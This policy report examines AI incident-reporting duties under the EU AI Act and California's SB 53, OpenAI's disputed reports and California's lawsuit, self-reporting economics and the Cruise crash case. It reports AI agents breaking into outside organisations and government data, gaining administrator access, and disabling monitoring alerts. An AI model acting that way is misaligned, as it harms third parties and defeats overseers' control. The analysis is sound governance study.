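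Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, since it reported only the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious of its known incidents. OpenAI's dispute with the researchers over the facts could equally explain why it did not report the RubyGems incident. A court can use the text of the Act to decide whether a narrow interpretation is correct, but resolving the factual dispute depends on the agents' logs, which OpenAI holds.

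Accounts of what OpenAI reported to Brussels conflict on one point:

| Incident | Euractiv, 18 September | The Next Web, before 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Reported | Does not address whether OpenAI reported it |
| German wiki | Not reported | Reported, on an unknown date |
| RubyGems | No formal report | Not discussed |

The order of the articles does not fit a late filing, which would be the natural explanation for the conflict over the wiki. The Next Web's article must have come first, because it describes a disclosure framework that OpenAI published on 16 September as still to come. Euractiv attributes only its statement about RubyGems to the Commission's spokesperson. For the wiki it relies on its own coverage from earlier in the month, so it may have repeated outdated information. Both outlets also seem to draw on the same warning from the Commission that incident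 reports are "not just a tick-box", and one of them may have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson meant.

The Next Web's account is better supported because it relays a confirmation that Reuters obtained from a named official. OpenAI probably reported Hugging Face and, at some point, the wiki, but it probably had not formally reported RubyGems by 18 September. Contact between a company and the AI Office does not count as a formal report.

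The wiki and RubyGems incidents both happened before August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, but the duty to report already applied. If OpenAI knew of a reportable incident in June and had still not reported it in September, the Commission could argue that the breach continued after that power took effect. OpenAI could reply that the breach was complete when the reporting deadline passed, before the Commission could impose fines.

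OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not cover unreleased models. It has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. The Next Web notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the wiki also ran on an unreleased model. If they did, OpenAI could argue that its reports to Brussels were voluntary and that its failure to report RubyGems was not a breach.

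On 16 September, OpenAI published the new framework and disclosed further cases of misbehaviour by its models. In the framework, it promises to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". This promise is broader than any duty in SB 53 or the AI Act, but it is voluntary. An authority therefore cannot fine OpenAI simply for breaking it, though California's consumer-protection law could apply if the promise misled the public.

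### Other developers, and Australia

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned of the earliest events about three months late. Mission Local lists a similar case at Meta, where an AI system gained unauthorised access to another organisation's working systems, and finds that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at either company. Google was also late with a disclosure about its Gemini models.

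California's complaint against OpenAI, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), alleges that in June 2026 the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. The Australian case centres on the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bonta is probably referring to this case when he mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information in the complaint.

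In a case like the Medicare one, a developer could expose confidential data in Australia and have a good argument that it owed no report to the EU or California. EU data-protection law does not normally protect Australian patients' records in an Australian government database, so exposing them would probably not count as a serious incident on that ground. Exposing data does not by itself meet California's definition either.

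The Australian government now plans to create a regulator and make incident reporting mandatory. A new duty would normally apply only to later events, so it is unlikely to help Australia penalise a developer for anything it failed to report in June. Australian officials could, however, get a report of the next incident without relying on the developer's goodwill or on news from abroad.

### Enforcement in the EU

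News coverage has described several kinds of official action as "investigations". They differ in how far each authority has committed itself:

| Stage | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation by outsiders | Researchers' account of RubyGems, 11 September | A watchdog group's claim under SB 53, February |
| Formal demand for information | Requests from 29 August, with later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Subpoena to OpenAI, end of September |
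| Formal proceedings | Planned, according to a report in December | Lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November |
| Finding of a breach | None | None |

In August, the Commission sent its first requests for information to developers of the most advanced models and to more than 30 firms that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogue with developers.

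Officials could identify the second group on their own. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and anyone can see when it is missing. A firm that has not published one may still not be in breach. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, and a firm may dispute that its product is a general-purpose model. The Commission needed answers on these points before it could allege a violation.

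The Commission can order a developer to publish the summary because that duty is in Article 53, but it cannot order a developer to comply with the duty to report incidents. Its power is therefore clearest for a document that the public can already tell is missing.

In two speeches in October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the questions sent to leading developers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that they cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question is whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article,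 had not independently verified Euronews's report.

If Euronews is right, the AI Office first relied on voluntary cooperation, then issued a legal demand when that produced too little. A developer can be fined for answering the demand incompletely, but not for providing too few documents voluntarily. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to these cases, given its exemption for research and testing, and a developer could challenge a fine on the same grounds.

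The topics Virkkunen listed do not include late incident reporting. The published questions concern how developers prevent and notice escapes, though the AI Office may still ask about lateness, since an answer on monitoring could reveal when a company discovered an escape. This focus is sensible for an authority with doubtful legal ground on reporting, but it means the Commission has not yet tested in public what "without undue delay" requires.

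According to a December report, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings. The Commission had not yet done so four months after gaining its powers, and opening proceedings would not establish a violation.

### From an allegation to a lawsuit in California

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a private watchdog group, made the first prominent claim that a developer had violated SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in breach of the company's own safety commitments, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The alleged violation concerned the duty to follow a published safety framework, not incident reporting. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance with SB 53.

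Nolan wrote that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The state would have to prove more than one violation to reach that amount, and the Midas Project cannot take the claim to court itself.

Bonta's own investigation began with Hugging Face. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models, a broader scope than the July attack. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said at the time that the company would provide information about the incident and its response, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected.

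Bonta says the information OpenAI provided was far from sufficient. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI has not accepted the accusation and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

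During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta has since called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. As IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI reported these losses of control itself, and nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Many may have ended inside OpenAI's own systems without harming anyone. Most may not have met any law's definition of a reportable event, so the number can't be used to calculate how many reports OpenAI failed to make.

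Losses of control inside a company are especially hard for an authority to discover. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and could warn others, and researchers could find the posts on the German wiki. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. In a case like that, the company attacked is the developer itself, and no one outside it sees the break-in.

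### What California is suing for

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption lists two legal bases. One is California's Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public officials to seek to end a public nuisance, which is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

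The suit appears to make no separate claim under SB 53. Neither the caption nor the introduction to the complaint mentions the act, and IBTimes UK describes only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still be involved indirectly, because a business practice that violates another statute is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, and the state can prove the violation as part of its unfair-competition claim. But the main theory is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public through unsafe testing.

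Bonta would have struggled to sue OpenAI for not reporting the attack, because state officials had decided that it was not reportable under SB 53. A claim about misleading statements does not depend on whether the attack was reportable. Bonta alleges, for example, that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own internal policies. Similar facts might support a claim that OpenAI broke its framework under SB 53, but in this suit Bonta uses them to argue that OpenAI's assurances were false.

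The requested remedies are also broader than SB 53's penalties. Reuters reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop violating the law and to make its testing and development safe. Such an order could change how OpenAI works in a way that a $1 million penalty would not. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged misconduct. The reported requests do not include a duty to report future incidents, although a court order or settlement could contain one.

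The civil penalties could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement.

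Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new disclosure framework. The cases at Anthropic and Meta support his point about other laboratories, but that point does not answer the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from an investigator. OpenAI's published reports do not answer it either, because a company can publish a great deal about one attack while withholding details of dozens of other incidents.

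All of these remain allegations. Bonta makes them "based on information and belief", the usual wording when a plaintiff does not claim to know every fact first-hand. His office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit could also help him obtain what the subpoena did not, because each side in civil litigation can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), again focuses on unsafe development and testing.

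A later episode may fit SB 53 better than the Hugging Face attack does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using in its own work had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The act's exclusion for evaluations would not apply to that use, so the event would have been reportable if it met the act's other conditions for deception. OpenAI may have reported it to the state confidentially.

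### How many incidents go unreported?

These cases came to light because a victim, a researcher, a journalist or the developer spoke up, so they are weak evidence of how often developers comply in general. A study published in May 2026 scored public AI incidents against legal provisions. It found no evidence of a report for 82.9% of the incidents to which it treated serious-incident reporting as applicable.

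The study found public evidence of a report for 17.1% of applicable incidents. This figure is *r* × *v*, where *r* is the share of applicable incidents that companies reported to an authority and *v* is the share of those reports that left some public trace. Companies would have reported 17.1% of the incidents if every report left a trace, but 85.5% if only one in five did. The figure is therefore consistent with both widespread failure to report and fairly good compliance, and telling which occurred requires a separate estimate of *v*.

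*v* is probably low, because California keeps its incident reports confidential and the AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the ones it receives. Until a journalist asked the Commission about the German wiki incident and a spokesperson answered, an outsider would have found no evidence of a report and would have scored the incident as unreported. Even afterwards, two news outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had filed one.

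A missing report does not prove that anyone broke the law, even when the researcher can be sure that no report exists. In May 2026, Article 73's duty for high-risk systems had not taken effect. Article 55, which had applied since August 2025, and SB 53, which had applied since January 2026, covered only developers of the most capable models. If a bank's credit-scoring system had made a harmful decision in 2024 of the kind Article 73 describes, the bank's supplier would not have had to report it under that article.

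The result is more useful as a measure of what the public could learn about AI incidents from reporting rules than as a compliance rate. For more than four-fifths of the incidents in question, the study found no public sign that the company responsible had told an authority. To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher would also need to know whether a binding duty covered the company on the date of each incident and whether the authority had a report in its confidential files.

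## When does a developer gain by staying silent?

A developer gains by concealing an incident when reporting it would do the developer more harm than it expects from staying silent. The expected harm from silence depends on how likely the authority is to discover the incident, and how much worse the developer would then fare than if it had reported it. Economists developed this theory for polluting firms long before anyone applied it to AI. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) models a firm that could break both a pollution standard and a duty to report its pollution, and might get away with either.

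### Why a smaller penalty for reporting can save money

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model an authority that examines a fraction *p* of firms, at a cost of *c* each. Each violator it finds pays a fine of *s*, so a violator's expected fine is *ps*. The authority then offers a smaller but certain fine, *r*, to violators that report themselves, and does not examine them. A violator reports itself if *r* ≤ *ps*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, breaking the rule costs a firm the same on average as before, so the same firms break it, but the authority no longer spends money examining those that report themselves.

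Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule. The authority examines one firm in ten, at $10,000 each, and fines the violators it finds $1 million. Without self-reporting, it pays for 100 examinations. If it lowers the fine to $100,000 for firms that confess, violators face the same expected fine either way and are assumed to tell the truth. The authority then examines only 90 of the other 900 firms, which saves $100,000. Violators that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount.

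Malik (1993) independently analysed self-reporting of pollution that varies by chance. Chance also affects whether an AI system causes harm, since a developer controls its precautions but not whether an agent opens the wrong valve. Kaplow and Shavell show that their result still holds in such cases. The firm chooses how much risk to take and, if harm follows, compares *r* with *ps* as before.

The result holds only if firms know what they have done, know the odds of discovery and have enough money to pay *s*. The authority must also keep examining silent firms, even though none of them will have a violation to report if the scheme works. Finally, reports must be cheap to process. If each confession costs *d* to handle, the saving per violator is *pc* − (1 − *p*)*d*. In the example, the authority saves $550 per violator when *d* is $500, but loses $800 when *d* is $2,000. A duty to report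 near misses could have this problem, because near misses are likely to be far more common than serious incidents.

### The condition for an AI developer

Let *R* be the full cost to a developer of reporting an incident, including sanctions for the incident itself, delays to its products and damage to its reputation. If it stays silent and the authority finds out, it bears *R* plus a penalty *F* for not reporting. With detection probability *p*, it reports if

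*R* ≤ *p*(*R* + *F*), which means *p* ≥ *R* / (*R* + *F*).

This is Kaplow and Shavell's condition with *R* in place of *r* and *R* + *F* in place of *s*. Lawsuits could make up much of *R*, since reporting risks may increase a company's liability to customers those risks have harmed (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Details of how a developer uses its own models could also expose its working methods to competitors (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). The table's value for *R*, $50 million, is purely illustrative.

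| Penalty *F* for not reporting | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum for one violation) | 98% |
| $60 million (a tenth of the EU maximum below) | 45% |
| $600 million (EU maximum for a developer with $20 billion in turnover) | 8% |

At California's maximum penalty, this developer gains by staying silent unless discovery is almost certain. At the EU maximum, a one-in-ten chance of discovery is enough to make it report, but only if it expects the Commission to impose the maximum. It may also expect the Commission to struggle to prove a breach. If the Commission had an even chance of proving one, the expected penalty would fall to $300 million, and the chance of discovery needed to make the developer report would rise to 14%.

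When the law does not require a report, *F* is zero and a developer gains by staying silent at any detection probability below 100%. California law may often not require one, since *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside the state's definition.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a condition of the same form to companies that handle personal data, and concludes that the detection probability matters more than the penalty. That is right when the penalty is small compared with *R*. Doubling California's penalty to $2 million would lower the detection probability needed only from 98% to 96%. But doubling the EU maximum would halve the probability needed to 4%, so large penalties can still make a considerable difference.

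Nobody outside the companies can measure the detection probability directly, because the number of undiscovered incidents is unknown. *Deviant Machines* calls this number the "dark figure", a term from criminology. It cites a dataset by Cable and colleagues (2026) that moved the earliest known activity by escaped agents from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. These late discoveries suggest that some activity stays hidden for months. The developer's decision depends on its estimate of *p*, which may be too high or too low.

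The penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile is *R*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With *R* at $50 million, that is $450 million when *p* is 10%, and nearly $5 billion when *p* is 1%. Similarly, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves that if a policyholder can profit from a false report with no chance of being found out, no finite penalty makes honesty its best choice. The insurer can improve its checks, remove that report from the options or accept the problem. Requiring developers to sign a statement when no incident has occurred would likewise remove silence as an option, but they could still lie.

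### Making reports cheaper

An authority can also lower the cost of reporting. If $20 million of the developer's $50 million is sanctions the authority can waive, a report costs $30 million, while discovery after silence still costs $51 million under California's penalty. The probability of discovery needed to make reporting cheaper than silence falls from 98% to 59%. California would have to raise its maximum penalty to $35 million to achieve the same reduction.

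Confidentiality can encourage reporting even more. If a confidential report costs the developer $10 million because customers never hear of it, but later exposure would cost $51 million, reporting costs less on average once the chance of exposure exceeds about 20%. California keeps its incident reports confidential, so its system may encourage more reporting than the size of its penalty suggests.

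*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for developers that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also supported protection from liability. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that no voluntary scheme is likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations, and that governments will have to require some disclosure. This is reasonable, because developers could still lose customers even if an authority waived its fines.

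Too much leniency can also weaken deterrence. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the reduced fine equals the expected fine for staying silent, so firms have as much reason as before to avoid violations. But if a violator faces a 10% chance of a $20 million sanction, a full waiver for self-reporting cuts its expected sanction from $2 million to nothing, and it may take less care. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find that when enforcement is weak and misconduct is profitable, discounts for self-reporting can increase social harm by making misconduct even more profitable.

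The exceptions in *Frontier AI Auditing* reduce this risk, but they withdraw leniency from some of the cases an authority most needs to hear about. Companies may come forward mainly with small problems anyway. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined a policy under which the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for violations that companies discover, disclose and correct themselves, and found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor.

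### When it pays not to look

The reporting condition depends on the developer knowing about the incident. If the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers an incident, the developer can avoid that duty by not looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe the same problem in environmental law, where firms can audit themselves more cheaply than a regulator can but fear that the regulator will use the results against them.

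A larger penalty for not reporting can make this problem worse. The developer with *R* of $50 million, a 10% detection probability and a possible penalty of $600 million will report an incident it knows about, because reporting costs $50 million and silence has an expected cost of $65 million. If it never finds the incident, it has a 10% chance of losing $50 million when someone else does, for an expected cost of $5 million. Ignorance therefore saves it $45 million. With a penalty of $1 million, the developer would conceal a known incident at an expected cost of $5.1 million, so ignorance would save it only $100,000.

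Developers have commercial reasons to look for faults, since customers dislike unreliable products. The incentive not to look is strongest for searches with little commercial value, such as checking old logs for harm to people who were never customers. An authority can counter this incentive with a separate duty to monitor, like the one in the EU Code, but only if it also penalises poor monitoring.

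*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) explains the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts can treat a company as knowing a fact if it was aware of a high probability of that fact and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. One of the paper's examples is a senior manager who orders compliance staff not to run new checks until the next scheduled audit. The doctrine would be harder to apply to a developer that never built the tool for such a check, since US Supreme Court precedent requires deliberate action to avoid learning the fact.

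### Harm that continues during the silence

Early reports can also limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds cleanup costs to the theory and points out that a firm that stays silent cleans up only when an authority catches it. A developer could quietly repair its own model, but warning every customer would risk exposure. In the invented example of the burned workers, other plants could have run the same faulty agent for months.

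If further accidents would add $200 million to the developer's eventual liability, the detection probability needed to make silence unprofitable under California's penalty falls from 98% to 20%. But a developer counts only the harm it expects to pay for, and some victims will never sue. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* models emissions disclosure rules in which the information has value in itself, as well as through its effect on firms' behaviour. Similarly, a hospital that learns of a fault in an AI model could switch to another.

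### Firms that cannot pay

Kaplow and Shavell limit the sanction to the violator's wealth because a company cannot lose more than it has. With this limit, a large statutory penalty can deter little more than a small one. A developer with $60 million in assets and an *R* of $50 million will report only if the detection probability is at least 83%, whether the penalty is $10 million or $600 million. If it has only $40 million, reporting would ruin it and being discovered would be no worse, so it gains by staying silent whenever it has any chance of escaping notice.

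Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay the penalties it owes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI developers will be judgment-proof and whether their industry is too big to fail. A very large developer could pay a heavy fine, but it might expect the government to avoid imposing one that threatened the company's survival. That expectation would weaken the penalty much as a lack of money would.

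### Who gets inspected, and how often

The examples so far treat the detection probability as fixed, but an authority can choose whom to inspect. Kaplow and Shavell find, in a version of their model with several kinds of violation, that the authority should inspect firms most often when they report nothing. Among firms that admit a violation, it should inspect those with more serious violations less often. A developer with a safe model would face many of the inspections, since it too has nothing to report.

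Repeated inspections also raise the chance of discovery. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor that inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a particular faulty control in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. If the same odds applied to a concealed incident, one audit would make silence unprofitable at the EU maximum, but it would take 11 in California. The calculation assumes that the fault remains and that each audit has an independent chance of finding it, but evidence of a past incident may disappear when the developer deletes its logs.

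A developer that gets caught can also expect the authority to inspect it more closely. If that would cost it another $50 million, the probability of detection needed to deter it under California's penalty falls from 98% to about 50%. A small statutory penalty can therefore deter a company more effectively if it expects to deal with the same authority for years.

An authority may, however, inspect less when penalties rise. Game theorists study this in "inspection games", where an inspector weighs the cost of each inspection against the chance of finding something. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty reduces inspections and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. Here, inspections settle at the rate *R* / (*R* + *F*), at which silence and reporting cost the developer the same. If an inspection costs $100,000 and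 the authority values a discovery at $1 million, one silent developer in ten will be hiding something, whether *F* is $1 million or $600 million. Economists have debated whether the paradox holds when the same parties meet repeatedly or more players take part.

The effect of higher fines on concealment depends on the inspector's motives. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether AI operators remove the influence of deleted data from their models. It assumes that the auditor wants to maximise fine revenue minus the cost of auditing. In the simple game above, such an auditor would find inspections more worthwhile as fines rose, and concealment would fall. An authority that cares only about finding incidents, and whose fines go to the treasury, has no such reason to inspect more.

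Journalists can also discover incidents. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models news media that monitor developers' safety practices and inform users. But in *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulators invest too little in their own checks when the media can investigate developers accurately. If a regulator and the press each had an independent 20% chance of finding an incident, their combined chance would be 36%, but only 20% if the regulator relied on the press alone.

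Better monitoring software may not help if staff don't have time to review all its alerts. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. Suppose software flags 1,000 events, including all 20 real violations, but staff can review only 100. If they choose at random, they will find two violations on average, so the detection probability is 10%.

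### The people who decide

The employees who decide whether to report may have different interests from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date could lose out by filing a report, even if the report would save the company money. Admati and colleagues find that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether it targets the company or the managers themselves.

Personal penalties can deter employees whom a corporate fine does not affect, and can work even when the company has no money. Kaplow and Shavell show that the threat of prison for concealment makes reporting more attractive, and that the authority need not imprison anyone if everyone reports. But an engineer who fears punishment for causing an incident may hide it from the company, which then has nothing to report. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Han, 2015) studies how to divide sanctions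 between companies and employees when employees confess or companies report them.

EU aviation law combines a duty to report with "just culture", the principle that staff should not face punishment for honest mistakes, and requires authorities to remove identities from reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for providers' duties under Article 73 of the AI Act. This would give engineers less reason to hide mistakes, but the company would still fear losing customers.

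When several people share the blame, an authority can encourage them to race to confess. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, analyse policies in which the reduction in each person's penalty depends on the order in which they confess. The race speeds up detection and strengthens deterrence. Even without a race, concealment becomes riskier as more people know. If each of 20 engineers had an independent 5% chance of telling the authority, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would do so.

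### Why missed periodic reports are different

When a developer skips a periodic report, the authority learns of the breach almost at once, so *p* is close to 1. If discovering the breach also revealed what the report should have contained, the developer would gain nothing by skipping it, and any penalty above zero would be enough to deter it. Leniency for confessing a missed deadline would serve no purpose, because the authority already knows about it. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that police watching a road would save little effort if drivers announced their illegal turns in advance.

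However, the authority learns only that the report is missing. Let *u* be the chance that it then discovers the incident the report should have listed. Ignoring any separate penalty for concealing that incident, an honest report costs the developer *R* and skipping it costs *F* + *uR*, so the developer files if *F* ≥ (1 − *u*)*R*.

For a routine report with no bad news, *R* may be only a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time, so a $1 million penalty would be enough to make the developer file. If the report should reveal the $50 million incident and the chance of discovery, *u*, is 10%, the penalty must be at least $45 million. With a $1 million penalty, the developer would pay the fine and keep the incident secret. The $45 million is a tenth of the $450 million needed to secure an incident report at the same chance of discovery, because a missed deadline is almost certain to be penalized.

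An authority can reduce the penalty it needs by inspecting developers that miss deadlines. If inspections raised *u* to 60%, a penalty of $20 million would be enough. The authority can also charge a daily penalty until the report arrives. The EU's maximum for AI systems would be about $2.7 million a day for a $20 billion developer, so the total would pass $45 million on the 17th day. The developer might then file a false report to stop the payments, and whether it gained by doing so would again depend on the chance of discovery.

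## What happened when driverless-car companies withheld crash information?

A company needs a state permit to run cars without drivers on California's roads, and the state can suspend the permit immediately if the company's conduct puts the public at risk. Driverless cars are therefore AI systems released under something close to the strong form of a reporting condition. In October 2023, California immediately suspended the permit of Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. One of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian along the street, and Cruise had left this out of its accounts of the crash.

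### State permits and federal crash reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues driverless-car companies separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport, also supervises the companies that carry passengers.

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required the companies it names to report certain crashes. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the requirement, covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely can face a civil penalty of up to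 $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. This is a weaker form of enforcement than a permit condition, because the federal reporting duty does not depend on a permit that NHTSA could suspend.

The order leaves companies little room to argue about what they must report. A crash on a public road must be reported if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had a listed result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag. This applies even if the system did not cause the crash. The deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which includes news stories, lawsuits and unverified allegations. The EU's rules for high-risk systems instead start the deadline only once the provider has established a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm.

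### What Cruise told three authorities

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The next day, Cruise showed the DMV and the state's highway patrol a video that ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023). A Cruise official also telephoned the Public Utilities Commission that day. He said that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, but he did not disclose the second movement, according to a declaration in the files of the California Public Utilities Commission (2023).

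NHTSA received more information. In a videoconference that morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that portion from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video later that day and then filed its written report, which was due within one day of the crash. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left the dragging out of both this report and its follow-up of 11 October. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement between the regulator and the company, records that Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November.

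By then the DMV had known for weeks. It learned of the second movement from "another government agency" and received the full video from Cruise on 13 October. *What to Know*, by the law firm JNY Law, identifies the agency as NHTSA, which is plausible because NHTSA had held the full video since 3 October. Officials therefore discovered the omission because Cruise gave different evidence to different authorities and officials at those authorities talked to one another. They needed no inspection or whistleblower, although the decisive evidence came from the company's own cameras.

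The full video also makes it harder to say what Cruise was trying to hide from NHTSA, since a company trying to deceive the agency would probably not have sent it the video. But sending it did not excuse the false report, and Cruise accepted responsibility for the criminal charge that followed, providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

### The suspension and the fines

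The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. In its order on the testing permit, the DMV also treated the omission as a danger in itself, because it made it harder for officials to judge promptly whether the cars were safe.

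The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit without first winning a court case. Cruise could demand a hearing within 60 days, but the demand would not pause the suspension, and police could impound any car that Cruise ran under the suspended permit. The suspension would last until Cruise satisfied the DMV that it had corrected the problems, so delay hurt the company rather than the DMV. But the suspension was not automatic, because the DMV first had to find out about the dragging and then decide to act.

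The fines took much longer:

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

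The California Public Utilities Commission opened its case on 1 December 2023 with the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving it incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. In a later ruling, a commission judge asked why the company should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days from 3 to 18 October when the commission lacked the full facts. Cruise raised its offer to that amount.

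Claims Journal (2024) describes $112,500 as the maximum penalty the commission could impose. That was the maximum at the $7,500 daily rate, but the judge had also mentioned other sections of the state's utilities code. Fortune (2024) reported that the commission's case could cost Cruise $1.5 million. A separate federal penalty was also $1.5 million.

NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty may have been close to the maximum for the two false reports, even though it was far below the $139.4 million cap. The first report went uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23. At the daily maximum that NHTSA quoted in 2025, those 54 days come to just over $1.5 million. The parties did not explain in the consent order how they reached their figure, and the order also settled any penalties over Cruise's other crash reports. Cruise had reviewed those reports and added details to four, all about low-speed crashes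 without severe injuries.

Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors filed the criminal charge but agreed not to pursue it if Cruise met its obligations for three years, including cooperating with investigations and running a safety compliance programme. Although Cruise had withheld information earlier, prosecutors were lenient partly because it provided a great deal after the government began investigating, including information that the government could not otherwise have obtained. They also gave Cruise credit for a thorough internal investigation and for the departure of the employees responsible.

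### What the permit was worth

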